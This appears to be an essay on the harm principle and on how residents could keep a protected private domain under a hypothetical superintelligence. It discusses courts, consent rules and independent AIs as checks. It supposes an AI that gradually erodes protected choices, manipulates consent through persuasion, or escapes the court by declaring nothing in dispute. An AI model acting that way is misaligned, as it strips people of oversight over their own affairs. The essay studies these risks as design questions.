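Harcourt (1999) argued in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* that the principle had already stopped settling disputes, even without a superintelligence to trace harms. In the 1960s, American and British liberals used it to oppose laws against homosexuality and pornography, while conservatives openly defended enforcing morality. By the 1990s, conservatives were also basing their arguments on harm. In November 1998, 14 Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their liquor stores and bars, and the mayor defended the closures by citing home values and the quality of life. New York's mayor cracked down on graffiti and public drinking because he believed that minor disorder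 led to murder. Opponents of drug laws, who had once described marijuana use as a victimless crime, now emphasized the harm done by the war on drugs.

Once both sides could point to harm, they had to compare harms, and the harm principle doesn't explain how. Harcourt considers the reply that we should examine the evidence more carefully, since some of these claims may be false. He answers that most human activities involve some harm, so the idea of harm alone excludes very little. He thinks Mill, Hart and Feinberg could limit that idea only by relying on other values. Mill relied on human self-development, Hart on preventing suffering, and Feinberg on consistency and equal treatment.

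A superintelligence could supply careful evidence about which acts harm others. It might prove that graffiti doesn't lead to murder, which would remove one excuse for interference. But it could also find a real, if tiny, harm in almost everything people do. Better evidence would then worsen Harcourt's problem, which is that the harm principle can't settle which acts to restrict once every side can point to a harm.

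Claims of harm did not eliminate private life. Many of Harcourt's examples concern businesses and public places, and Chicago's closures left people free to drink at home. In 2003, four years after his article, the Supreme Court struck down laws against private sex between consenting adults of the same sex. *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* (Smith 2004) therefore goes too far in concluding that we should retire the principle because it gives advocates an unearned rhetorical advantage. But the history does suggest that designers should state which interests count and how large a harm must be to justify interference, instead of relying on the word "harm" alone.

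### Boundaries that people make

If designers have to choose these thresholds, then institutions create the private sphere rather than discover it. A bedroom is private because the law keeps strangers out, the door has a lock, and guests know to knock. All three could change, and so could the reasons for them. For example, nobody needed a rule about running conscious programs at home until people thought that computers might suffer.

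This weakens the claim that no choice is self-regarding. That claim would defeat the case for a protected domain if the domain had to consist of acts that affect no one. But a domain can instead rest on an agreement that certain effects give other people no right to interfere. A domain created by agreement can still be real, just as debts are real even though institutions create money.

The agreement still needs a moral defence. Carlsmith argues that decent people give some weight to what others want, just because they want it, even if their values seem pointless. He imagines someone who wakes up in a peaceful civilization where nobody suffers and all resources go into making paperclips. Carlsmith thinks the visitor should probably leave this civilization alone, even if he could take over and make better use of its factories. Carlsmith doesn't claim that this attitude is neutral. Liberals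 tolerate paperclips but not torture, even inside someone's own home, and they have to defend that choice.

Institutions can also take away what they create. In the picture Carlsmith takes from Yudkowsky, only ethics or hard power can make an agent respect a boundary. The valley's residents would have no hard power against a superintelligence, so they would depend entirely on its ethics.

LawAI is more confident that institutions can protect people. It argues that elections, individual rights and the separation of powers prevent any single institution from becoming dominant, and it sees no obvious path from advanced AI in a democracy to such dominance. If that is right, the valley's residents could appeal to several powers. But this is mainly a reason not to let one superintelligence run everything beyond the ridge, and it helps the residents little once one does.

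### Who decides disputed cases

Suppose a resident takes a new drug that lets her go without sleep, and outsiders complain that it makes its users reckless. Somebody has to decide whether taking it falls within her protected domain. If the superintelligence decides by consulting idealized preferences, those preferences determine the size of everyone's domain. If it ruled each year that 2% of the choices still protected had become other people's business, only about 36% of the original choices would remain protected after 50 years, even though no single ruling had looked like an attack on the protected domain.

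LawAI suggests a limit on this authority in discussing an AI that reflects on values for humanity. In the liberal version, the AI may propose policies and defend them in public but has no special power to impose them. A superintelligence could likewise argue that the drug was dangerous without having the final say.

A fixed list of protected choices would be the easiest rule to check, but it would need exceptions, and someone would have to interpret them. If the list included "food, drink and medicine", the resident could take the drug. But the list would also protect a medicine whose users breathed out a deadly virus, and it would be unclear whether a brain implant counts as medicine.

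A human court could deal with new cases and explain its decisions. It could include judges from inside and outside the valley, to be fair to both sides. But the judges might have no way to find out whether the drug made people reckless except by asking the superintelligence, and if they always believed its answers, it would in effect decide the cases. They would need evidence from independently built AIs, or from trials that people could check for themselves. They would also have to work quickly. If each of the valley's 4,000 households had one dispute a year, the court would hear 16 cases every working day.

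The residents could instead insist that nobody may change the boundary without their consent. This would prevent the gradual loss of choices, but if every adult had to agree, even sensible changes would fail. If each of the 7,000 adults independently had a 99.9% chance of accepting a change, the chance that all of them would accept it would be less than one in a thousand. A consent rule that covered real spillovers would also be unfair to outsiders, because the residents could refuse to let anyone discuss their smoke. And a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to get consent for any change.

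Each of these rules works better for a different part of the boundary. A short list could protect the most personal matters, such as what a resident reads, believes or does with her own body, unless they gravely endangered others. Only she could waive this protection, so one stubborn neighbour could not stop her, and the majority could not waive it for her. The court could decide the remaining disputes, and whoever wanted to narrow a domain would bear the burden of proof. Either side should be able to bring a case, or the superintelligence could avoid the court by declaring that nothing was in dispute.

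The court would have no police of its own, so its rulings would protect the residents only if the designers had built the superintelligence to obey those rulings even when it was sure the judges were wrong.
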